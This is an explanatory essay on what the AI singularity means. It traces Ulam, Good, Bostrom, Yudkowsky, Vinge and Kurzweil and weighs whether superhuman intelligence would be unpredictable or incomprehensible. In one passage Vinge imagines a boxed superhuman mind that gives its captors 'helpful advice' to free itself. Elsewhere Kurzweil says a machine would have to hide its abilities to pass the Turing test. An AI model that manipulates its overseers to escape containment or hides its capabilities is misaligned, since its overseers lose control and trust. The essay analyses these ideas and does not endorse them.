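# Is the AI singularity an incomprehensible break, or a threshold people adapt to?

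## What does "the singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier models of it fail. Most writers imagine this intelligence as a computer, but it could also be a network of machines, a person closely connected to a computer or a biologically improved brain. Writers agree on little else, especially on how the models would fail. Events might move too fast to follow, they might be impossible to forecast, or they might remain incomprehensible even after they had happened. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature, including the point at which technological growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.

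### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. For example, as x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001, the function 1/x climbs from 1 to 10 to 1,000, and at zero it has no value. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The absolute value function, which removes the minus sign from a number, equals zero at zero, but its graph has a sharp corner there and so no slope. This is a singularity under the dictionary entry in Danaylov (2012), *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, which requires only that a derivative fail to exist.

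Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who applied the word to superhuman machines, meant it in the milder sense. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he chose the word by analogy with a place where some regularity disappears, and added that nothing there has to become infinite. Sandberg complains that many people mistake the technological singularity for a literal mathematical one and then dismiss it as unphysical.

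The physical sense of "singularity" comes from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. At the centre of a black hole, its equations give infinite density. Most physicists do not expect to find a real infinity there and take the result as a sign that the theory no longer applies. According to a page from the Institute for Advanced Study, new laws must set in when a prediction ends in division by zero, and the singularity is only a hint that new knowledge is near. In this sense, a singularity is a gap in a theory that a better theory might fill.

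The event horizon is something else. It is the boundary around the centre from inside which no signal gets out. An observer who stays outside can never see what happens within. Yet nothing breaks down at the boundary itself, where the equations give finite values. If the black hole is large enough, a falling traveller crosses the horizon without noticing, and light from the outside world goes on arriving. (Near a small black hole, the difference in gravity between head and feet would kill the traveller first.)

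Writers on AI have compared the singularity to both the centre of a black hole and its event horizon, often without saying which they mean. In a 1983 passage quoted by Danaylov, Vinge compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Later authors usually say "event horizon". At the centre, existing laws fail for everyone, including anyone who arrives, but a horizon limits only what outsiders can see. People who pass through a horizon might find every moment ordinary.

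### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The first known use of "singularity" for technological change is in one sentence of an obituary for the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Ulam wrote that these made history seem to be nearing "some essential singularity", past which human affairs "as we know them" could not go on.

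That sentence is weak support for a theory. It is Ulam's paraphrase, without quotation marks, and he does not make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". In his correspondence with Oppenheimer (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957), Ulam described the first draft of the obituary as "written in haste". The sentence mentions neither machines nor intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) judged that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

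Ulam's sentence also doesn't include a claim that the future would be incomprehensible. Danaylov repeats an "alleged" definition in which von Neumann expected progress to become "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", and Vinge paraphrases the obituary in nearly the same words in his 2005 notes, but Ulam did not use the word "incomprehensibly" in his account of the conversation. Human affairs "as we know them" could end and be replaced by affairs that people know quite well once they live with them.

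"Essential singularity" has a technical meaning, which both men knew. It is the wildest kind of isolated singular point. However close to it one looks, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so no single value could fill the gap. Ulam may have meant this or may only have liked the phrase. On the next page of the obituary he likens von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", which extends a function beyond the region where it is first known. Such an extension cannot reach an essential singularity, but Ulam does not connect the two remarks. He reports that the forecasts were mostly right about the Second World War and the events before it, but wrong about a calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely to follow soon after.

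### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that the obituary lacks. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) never uses the word "singularity", and most of it concerns how a brain or a machine might store meaning. The paper is famous for a three-sentence argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
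2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

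Most writers now say "superintelligence" instead of Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Both terms mean roughly a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.

The argument is sound through the third step, which follows from the definition. The fourth step needs a further condition, because a machine may be a better engineer than any human and still improve itself only slightly, and its successor may manage even less. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, later made this condition explicit by comparison with nuclear fission. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is k, one initial improvement yields 1 + k + k² + … in all. This total is finite when k is below 1. It is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows until something physical stops it.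 Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which was too strong, because k depends on engineering and a definition cannot settle its value.

Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop into AI that improves its own software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that builds more chips. The software loop will probably be the first to run without people, and it has the shortest delays because training a model takes less time than building a factory. If software alone falls short of the threshold, software and chip technology together might still cross it.

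Good came close to saying that the result would be beyond understanding, but only in passing. Ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In another passage, reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he says that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way". He gives no argument for either remark. The second appears beside his forecast that people would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

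The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that the intelligence explosion will happen, describes the singularity its believers expect as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history" after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people deal with artificial agents (Thorstad 2024). His description does not mention comprehension.

### Speed, superintelligence and unpredictability

By the 1990s the word covered all of these ideas at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pulled them apart in a comment on Vinge's essay. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity and Predictability*, listed three things that the term might refer to:

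- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress became very fast, but the future stayed fairly predictable, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge got wrong. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past each other.

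Progress could become very fast without superintelligence. Bostrom's example is mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule. He expected it to make progress very fast by the standards of the time. But he declined to call the result a singularity, because people would still have to solve huge design problems, and it would take several years before nanotechnology made most goods.

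Superintelligence could also arrive without a burst of speed, in what Sandberg calls a "linear takeover". In this scenario, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows at a steady rate, Y = a + bt. The machines draw level when t = (X − a)/b, and progress doesn't accelerate then or afterwards. It might still shock people, because they notice differences near their own level far more keenly than differences far below it. A machine that has improved steadily for decades can therefore look stuck at the bottom and then seem to leap. For progress to stay linear after the crossing, Good's loop would have to be weak, with k well under 1, but nothing rules that out in advance. Bostrom also thought that superintelligence might not bring unpredictability, because people could work out a good deal about such a machine from the values its makers gave it.

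Unpredictability is common without either of the others, at least in a weaker form than Bostrom's. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher of an ordinary market, with no intelligent machines or advancing technology, in which this period's quantity sets the next price and that price sets the next quantity. For some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic. A small error in the starting figures then grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ measures how quickly nearby histories drift apart. The time at which the forecast becomes worthless is called the prediction horizon. Starting figures ten times more accurate delay it by only about 2.3/λ.

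The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had described something similar in the nineteenth century. He wrote of "singular points", such as when frost has loosened a rock on a mountainside and a push too small to notice decides which valley it falls into. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Maxwell held that prediction becomes impossible at such a point. The outcome can still be understood afterwards, since anyone who finds the rock in the left-hand valley can see how it got there.

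### Yudkowsky's three schools

Nine years after Bostrom, Yudkowsky, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grouped the meanings of "the singularity" into schools according to their arguments. He wanted each school to have premises and a conclusion, so he left out definitions that only name a date on a curve. He gave each school a moderate core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
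|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on them, the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
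| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than today's could use their intelligence to make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and intelligence climbs rapidly until it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has to deny that a superhuman mind makes the future unpredictable. They also have to deny the intelligence explosion, because progress driven by such minds would outpace the old trend. The remaining two strong claims also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because the claim that intelligence will climb rapidly to physical limits is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

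Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's lists overlap but don't match. Bostrom's Verticality, for instance, is a state of affairs, while Yudkowsky's accelerating change is a reason to expect one. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, which fits Verticality well enough and sets no limit on what people could understand. Yudkowsky holds that the event horizon was the original meaning, and credits Vinge with coining the term. The credit is fair for the modern idea, but Ulam used the word in his obituary of von Neumann 25 years before Vinge's 1983 article.

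Even the strong form of the event-horizon school makes a claim about forecasting, not comprehension. An event is unpredictable if no forecast made beforehand beats guessing, and incomprehensible if people could not understand it even afterwards, with explanation and time. Maxwell's rock is unpredictable but entirely comprehensible, as many surprises in history have been. Superhuman intelligence might be another such surprise, only far larger, or it might bring a world that humans without brain enhancement or a merger with machines could never understand, however long they lived in it.

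## What did Vernor Vinge say could not be understood?

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, often said between 1983 and 2008 that superhuman intelligence would take the world beyond human understanding. He did not always mean the same thing. Sometimes he meant that people could not forecast the future, and sometimes that they could not understand the world superhuman minds would run. In 1998, when critics pressed him, he claimed only that people could not understand the kind of progress those minds would make.

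Vinge first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec objecting at the conference that anyone who took part in the change would find it smooth and clear. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called his column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

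In the central passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that then "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". No later version of the claim is broader, since this one covers the whole world, and Vinge does not say how long this would last or whether explanation would help. In a 2001 interview quoted in the same entry, he said the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. That is a fair reason to distrust forecasts, because it is harder to guess what somebody else will invent than to plan one's own inventions. But people understand many things they had no part in creating, such as digestion and the weather.

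In the column, Vinge also complained as a writer that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge made the full case in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

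1. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
3. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

He gave the name "intelligence amplification" to the work on networks and interfaces, and thought it probably a much easier road than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. His suggested projects ran from chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and programs to direct links into the brain, where even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. He had hoped that amplification would also prove safer, and had to admit that he could not show it. One of his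 reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates a rather sinister elite. (In a later interview with Marshall, in *time will tell*, Vinge divided the routes into five "trajectories".)

Only one route to superhuman intelligence, a computer waking up by itself, leaves people out entirely. On the other routes, some of the superhuman minds would be people or include people as parts, and those minds might understand what everyone else could not.

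Vinge argued for a sudden change mainly by comparing it with the rise of humankind. Natural selection tests a design by whether the creatures that have it live or die, so every test happens in real time. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals, and that they would design still more intelligent successors in less and less time.

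This argument about speed gives a reason to expect a great deal of change in a short time, but people can often take their time checking an answer that a machine found in a second. When Vinge discussed what would happen a month or two after the first superhuman mind appeared, he again compared it to the rise of humankind and conceded that he had only analogies.

In his essay, Vinge first describes the failure of understanding as a problem for science-fiction writers. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their superhuman beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to an age after humans. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge described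 two ways round the wall. A writer can set civilisation back with an enormous disaster, or can limit how far progress can go, as he did in *A Fire Upon the Deep* by dividing the galaxy into "Zones".

Vinge's wall is a limit on foresight. Novelists reach it sooner than other forecasters because they need characters whose motives readers can follow, while a forecaster can predict that machines will hold most jobs without explaining anyone's motives. The wall is therefore weak evidence that nothing can be known about what comes after the singularity, and Vinge himself went on to say a good deal about it.

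### Weak and strong superhumanity

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year for you is about half a minute for them. Within a few years of your time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. The prisoner thinks faster than the captors but no better, which Vinge called weak superhumanity.

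Vinge thought strong superhumanity would be more than a human-like mind running faster, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. As an illustration, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He plainly thought not, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better.

Vinge used the dog example to separate the two kinds of superhumanity, and he did not say that people could never understand the strong kind, though his example comes close to implying it. If extra time does not give a dog human insight, extra time may not give a human strongly superhuman insight, which would then be incomprehensible and not merely surprising. This is the closest the essay comes to arguing that something could not be understood. The argument is only suggestive because, as critics soon objected, humans may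 already have something that dogs lack and that any mind needs to follow an explanation.

Weak superhumanity does not have this consequence. A fast human-like mind might make discoveries faster than people could absorb them, but a human with enough time could have made each one, so a human could presumably learn it. Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

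### The self, and good and evil

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. People remain separate when they talk because so little passes between them, but if minds could exchange thoughts as freely as the two halves of a brain do, it would be hard to say where one ended and the next began. Vinge asked what happens when pieces of an ego can be copied and merged, and when a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem it is working on. He thought these possibilities would make the new era essentially strange, however kindly it began.

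Immortality leads to the same problem. Vinge argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. But a mind that keeps growing must eventually feel little kinship with its original self.

Vinge included good and evil because he thought the usual frame for them assumes isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels. Suppose, to use an example that is not his, that someone makes a promise, then merges with four other minds and splits into three. It is not clear who owes what, or who deserves the blame if the promise is broken. Vinge thought some notions of ethics would still apply, perhaps including a rule he remembered from I. J. Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", and perhaps rules that separate self from others by the bandwidth of the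 connection.

Vinge gave more detail in a short 1996 essay, which he attached to his 1998 replies to critics as one "possible flavor of unknowability". Bacteria swap genes across a huge range of types, so the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions. Companies merge and split, and a failed firm's knowledge can live on in others. He imagined a worldwide network of superhuman minds that competed in this way, forming large organisms for hard problems and splitting into smaller souls, perhaps only human in size, for other work.

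A reader can follow all of this. The life Vinge describes is disorienting, and an unaided human might never know what it feels like, but he explains its general structure in a few hundred words. He seems to have been less sure that life after the singularity would be incomprehensible than his most quoted phrases suggest.

### "Completely unknowable" and the goldfish

Those phrases mostly come from interviews. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, Vinge told the magazine's editor Kevin Kelly that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Elon University's database of early internet predictions includes the passage. The sentence does not appear in the 1993 essay, and Vinge gives no argument for it beyond the usual comparison with the rise of humans among the animals.

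In a 1997 interview, Vinge compared explaining the modern world to Mark Twain with explaining it to a goldfish. Twain would be astonished but would catch up, while the goldfish would stay "permanently clueless" because it lacks the capacity to use the information. The philosopher Max More quotes the interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. The comparison is not in Vinge's essay, but it is his clearest expression of the claim that the singularity would be incomprehensible and not just unpredictable.

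The goldfish analogy is weaker as evidence. It shows that some minds cannot understand others, which nobody doubts, but leaves open whether humans would understand superhuman minds as little as goldfish understand humans. Vinge himself varied the size of the gap. In 1998 he compared the likely change to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added the goldfish comparison in brackets with a smiley.

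| Year | Vinge's wording | What it describes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | "far beyond our understanding" | The whole world, once greater intelligences exist | *Omni* column, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction |
| 1993 | "an opaque wall across the future" | The future as hard science-fiction writers saw it | *The Coming Technological Singularity* |
| 1995 | "completely unknowable" | Things beyond the singularity | *Wired* interview, in the database at Elon University |
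| 1997 | "essentially unknowable" | The change itself, compared with earlier technical change | Interview quoted by More |
| 1998 | "qualitatively less understandable" | Forms of progress that superhuman minds would bring | Replies to critics by Vinge |
| 2003 | "intrinsically unknowable" | The world afterwards, for people on the near side | Interview with Blaschke |

### The 1998 restatement

The economist Robin Hanson thought discussion of the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed for two weeks in September 1998 on an email list for Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

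Most people Vinge talked to doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine, but these commentators complained most often about unknowability. He answered with what he called the mild form of his claim, which he still thought very credible. It held that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

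Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the view that people could understand higher minds in a general way. His intuition was still that they could not, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. Beneath it, a vast system would correlate information outside awareness. The whole creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Most of what happens in a human mind is also outside awareness, so people can imagine such a creature fairly easily. Its decisions might make sense to them even if they could not trace the work behind them.

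Hanson was satisfied at first. In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) granted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the new wording hard to object to. The remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that descendants who had kept improving their technology for a billion years might be very hard to envision. Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted an analysis to support that.

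In an exchange of posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge repeated his two points and said that they left the form of the world afterwards entirely open. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept, and Vinge would not defend them.

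That summary is a little unfair, since it omits understanding, and a big change may be easy to understand. But the complaint has some force, because Vinge never said how to recognise the difference in kind. A new theory that takes ten years to learn, where an old one took five, is less understandable only by degree, while a theory that nobody could ever learn would fit the strong claim. Between these cases, people could use the results of progress and grasp its general principles without being able to understand the details. Vinge may have meant this, though the replies don't settle it.

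Vinge's restatement is a retreat from the *Wired* interview, because it drops "completely" and makes a comparison instead of an absolute claim. It is closer to a clarification of the 1993 essay, where he had written mainly about discarded models and the limits of extrapolation, and had freely described the minds that would exist after the singularity. His convictions seem to have changed less than his wording. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the basic idea had not changed significantly, and in the same interview called the world afterwards "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

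The final words of that sentence limit the claim to certain observers. Vinge had already agreed on the email list that someone who became greater than human would more properly call the singularity a "horizon". In 2008 he told Orban that he leaned more strongly than most people toward the view that we can't see beyond it, and used the goldfish again. He then allowed that the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

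### No takeoff, a hard one or a soft one

Vinge preferred scenarios to a single prediction, and he sorted them into three groups on the 1998 list:

- **No singularity:** superhuman intelligence never arrives, or it arrives and nobody recognises it.
- **Hard takeoff:** the transition to superhuman control is extremely fast. In notes he added in 2003 to a reprint of the essay, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, put it at a few hundred hours.
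- **Soft takeoff:** the transition lasts decades, perhaps more than a century.

In 1998, Vinge took seriously the idea that people might not recognise the singularity, because a superhuman creation might look to them like just another force of nature. He later seems to have dropped the idea, since he said in an interview for Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens* that the event would be "very obvious".

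Vinge ranked the possibilities in September 1998, though he joked that it was foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, with a superhuman mind emerging from a large number of small linked processors. Second was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a very gentle takeoff in which people and their machines gradually form one large organism.

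Vinge acknowledged that he had little support for the hard takeoff. He reasoned that Stone Age hunters must have seemed unnaturally fast and adaptable to the animals around them, and he told Orban about the Slammer worm, a computer virus that he remembered reaching nearly every machine it could infect within about 20 minutes. The worm shows how quickly copies can spread, but designing better minds is a different and probably slower task. Most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought a hundred-hour transition very unlikely, and Vinge found the prospect frightening. His worst case was an arms race in which two states might compress decades of espionage into the last few hours and hand all human judgment over to machines with destructive goals.

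The speed of the takeoff also affects how much people could understand. A transition of a few hundred hours would leave the new minds almost no time to explain anything, even if they were willing. In a soft takeoff, people could study the early superhuman systems and perhaps enhance themselves as they went. Vinge told his critics that in that case speculating about what superhumans would be like was "a matter of life and death".

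### The forecast and the symptoms

In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. In 2003 he still thought the range was reasonable.

Vinge based his predicted dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, held by the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. That means between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which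 case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of 1,000 takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, and a factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years. The disagreement about neurons alone could therefore move the date from 2007 to 2042. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

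Vinge listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite and eventually causing real technological unemployment. New ideas would also become commonplace faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In 1998 he added that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers.

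He also asked what people should see if no singularity was coming. In 1993 he expected hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. By 2003 he thought software the stronger obstacle, and offered a half-joking law that he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. The best possible effectiveness of a program, E, would grow only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

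E = c · log H

Every doubling of the hardware would then add the same amount, c · log 2, to the software's effectiveness. A thousandfold improvement in hardware would add only about ten times that amount. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he conceded that he had no measure of "effectiveness".

Vinge suggested in 1998 that people could tell which future was coming by watching how programmers build very large systems. If engineers kept using deterministic methods and specifying each step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint and a long series of failed projects. If they turned to non-deterministic methods modelled on biology, he would bet on the singularity, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms. AI developers have since turned to such methods by training neural networks instead of writing out the rules.

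## What did Ray Kurzweil mean, and does the break depend on who is looking?

Vernor Vinge conceded in 1998 that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon where other people saw a singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar concession in his definition. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Growth rates will still be finite, he adds, but so extreme that to "unenhanced biological humanity" the changes "will appear to rupture the fabric of human history".

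Later in the chapter, Kurzweil writes that the singularity seems an abrupt break "from our currently limited framework". He says he stresses "currently" because people will become vastly smarter as they merge with their technology. He told a Science Cheerleader reader who wanted a short version that you will not be able to follow the change "unless you merge with the intelligent technology we are creating".

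The word "appear" here covers both a mistaken belief and a real disadvantage. People who thought growth had become infinite would be wrong about the curve. But an unaided human who could not keep up really would have fallen behind, and knowing that the curve was finite would not help. Falling behind is not the same as meeting something incomprehensible, because people who fall behind may catch up.

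### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's reason for expecting such speed is what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, explains it in three parts:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution.
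2. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the exponential rate itself rises.
3. Any single method eventually runs out, and then a new one takes over. Chips with ever smaller transistors were the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling every year by 2001.

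Since then, Kurzweil's own figures have supported the first part of the law better than the second. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. Doubling every year for 18 years would have given about 262,000 times as much. The sequel puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, so it has grown longer, although under the second part of the law it should shrink. The sequel also states the law more modestly, as a claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

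### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted number is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He gets it by assuming that the rate doubles every decade. If it doubles in steps, the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times, and the tenth at 1,024 times:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

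His other figures fit the same method. Measured at the 2000 rate of progress, the twentieth century comes to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about 20 years of progress. A century's worth of progress at that rate takes 25 calendar years from 2000. The first decade supplies 20 years' worth, the second supplies 40, and five years at eight times the 2000 rate supply the last 40.

A rate that rises smoothly gives a smaller total:

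∫ 2^(t/10) dt from 0 to 100 = (10 / ln 2) × 1,023 ≈ 14,800 years

Both methods make the twenty-first century 1,024 times as productive as the twentieth, so Kurzweil's "about one thousand times greater" does not depend on the choice. Half of the stepwise total falls in the 2090s, when each day would bring nearly three years of progress. Kurzweil made this point in a talk summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, where 90 years bring 10,000 years of change and 100 years bring 20,000. (The summary compares this with "the last" 20,000 years, which is a far smaller claim, since little happened in most of them.)

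Kurzweil wrote that the first twenty years' worth of progress after 2000 would take fourteen years and the next twenty only seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess argues that this is absurd if taken literally. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. But a rate of progress that doubles every decade doesn't imply this. If the rate doubles smoothly, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total time has no limit. Bess's objection works only if Kurzweil's two intervals are a rule, and they were loose illustrations.

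The past is a harder problem for Kurzweil. Doubling every decade means growth of about 7% a year. At that rate, according to *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, people would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in all the time from 1,000,000 BC to 1992. The post takes progress to mean something like the advancement of human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and finds this result plainly wrong.

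Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, so earlier history counts for more than the post assumes. That helps a little, but he would still need to say what he is measuring. The claim may well be true of the calculations machines have performed. It is hard to believe of knowledge, since agriculture, writing and the germ theory of disease all came before 1992. Without a unit of progress, the 20,000-year figure comes from an assumption about doubling, and no one can check it.

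### Where 2045 comes from

The sum also gives no reason to pick 2045. Progress in the 2040s would run at 32 times the rate of 2000, but the rate would double again in the 2050s, and an exponential curve has no point at which it suddenly becomes steep. Kurzweil takes the date from a separate calculation about computer hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs.

In the questions and answers published with *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045, based on how fast he expected computing to grow. He estimated that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines would perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He put the capacity of all living human brains at the same figure. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 alone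 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, asks why the break should wait for the billionfold mark, since machines that matched all of humanity in the early 2030s would already be disruptive. Kurzweil thought this stage would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough, but he seems to have had no particular reason for choosing a billion. AI Impacts suggests that the billionfold mark makes some sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened.

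The hardware trend also has to become much faster. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings in roughly 15 years, or one every six months. At the sixteen-month pace in the 2024 book, the doublings would take 40 years and end in the early 2070s, unless spending on computers rose far above a trillion dollars a year.

The earlier date, 2029, is when Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. He first gave that year in 1999, and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under unusually strict rules. He expects machines to have surpassed people in some respects by then. To pass, he says, a machine would have to hide its abilities, because solving every mathematical problem instantly would give it away.

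Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2029 has aged much better. A 2018 survey of AI experts gave a combined forecast of 2060, but by May 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus also gave 2029, and its estimate later moved as early as 2026. He was less accurate about the method. In 2005 he expected the software to come from scanning and reverse-engineering the brain, but the systems he now cites as progress, such as GPT-4, learned from enormous amounts of text.

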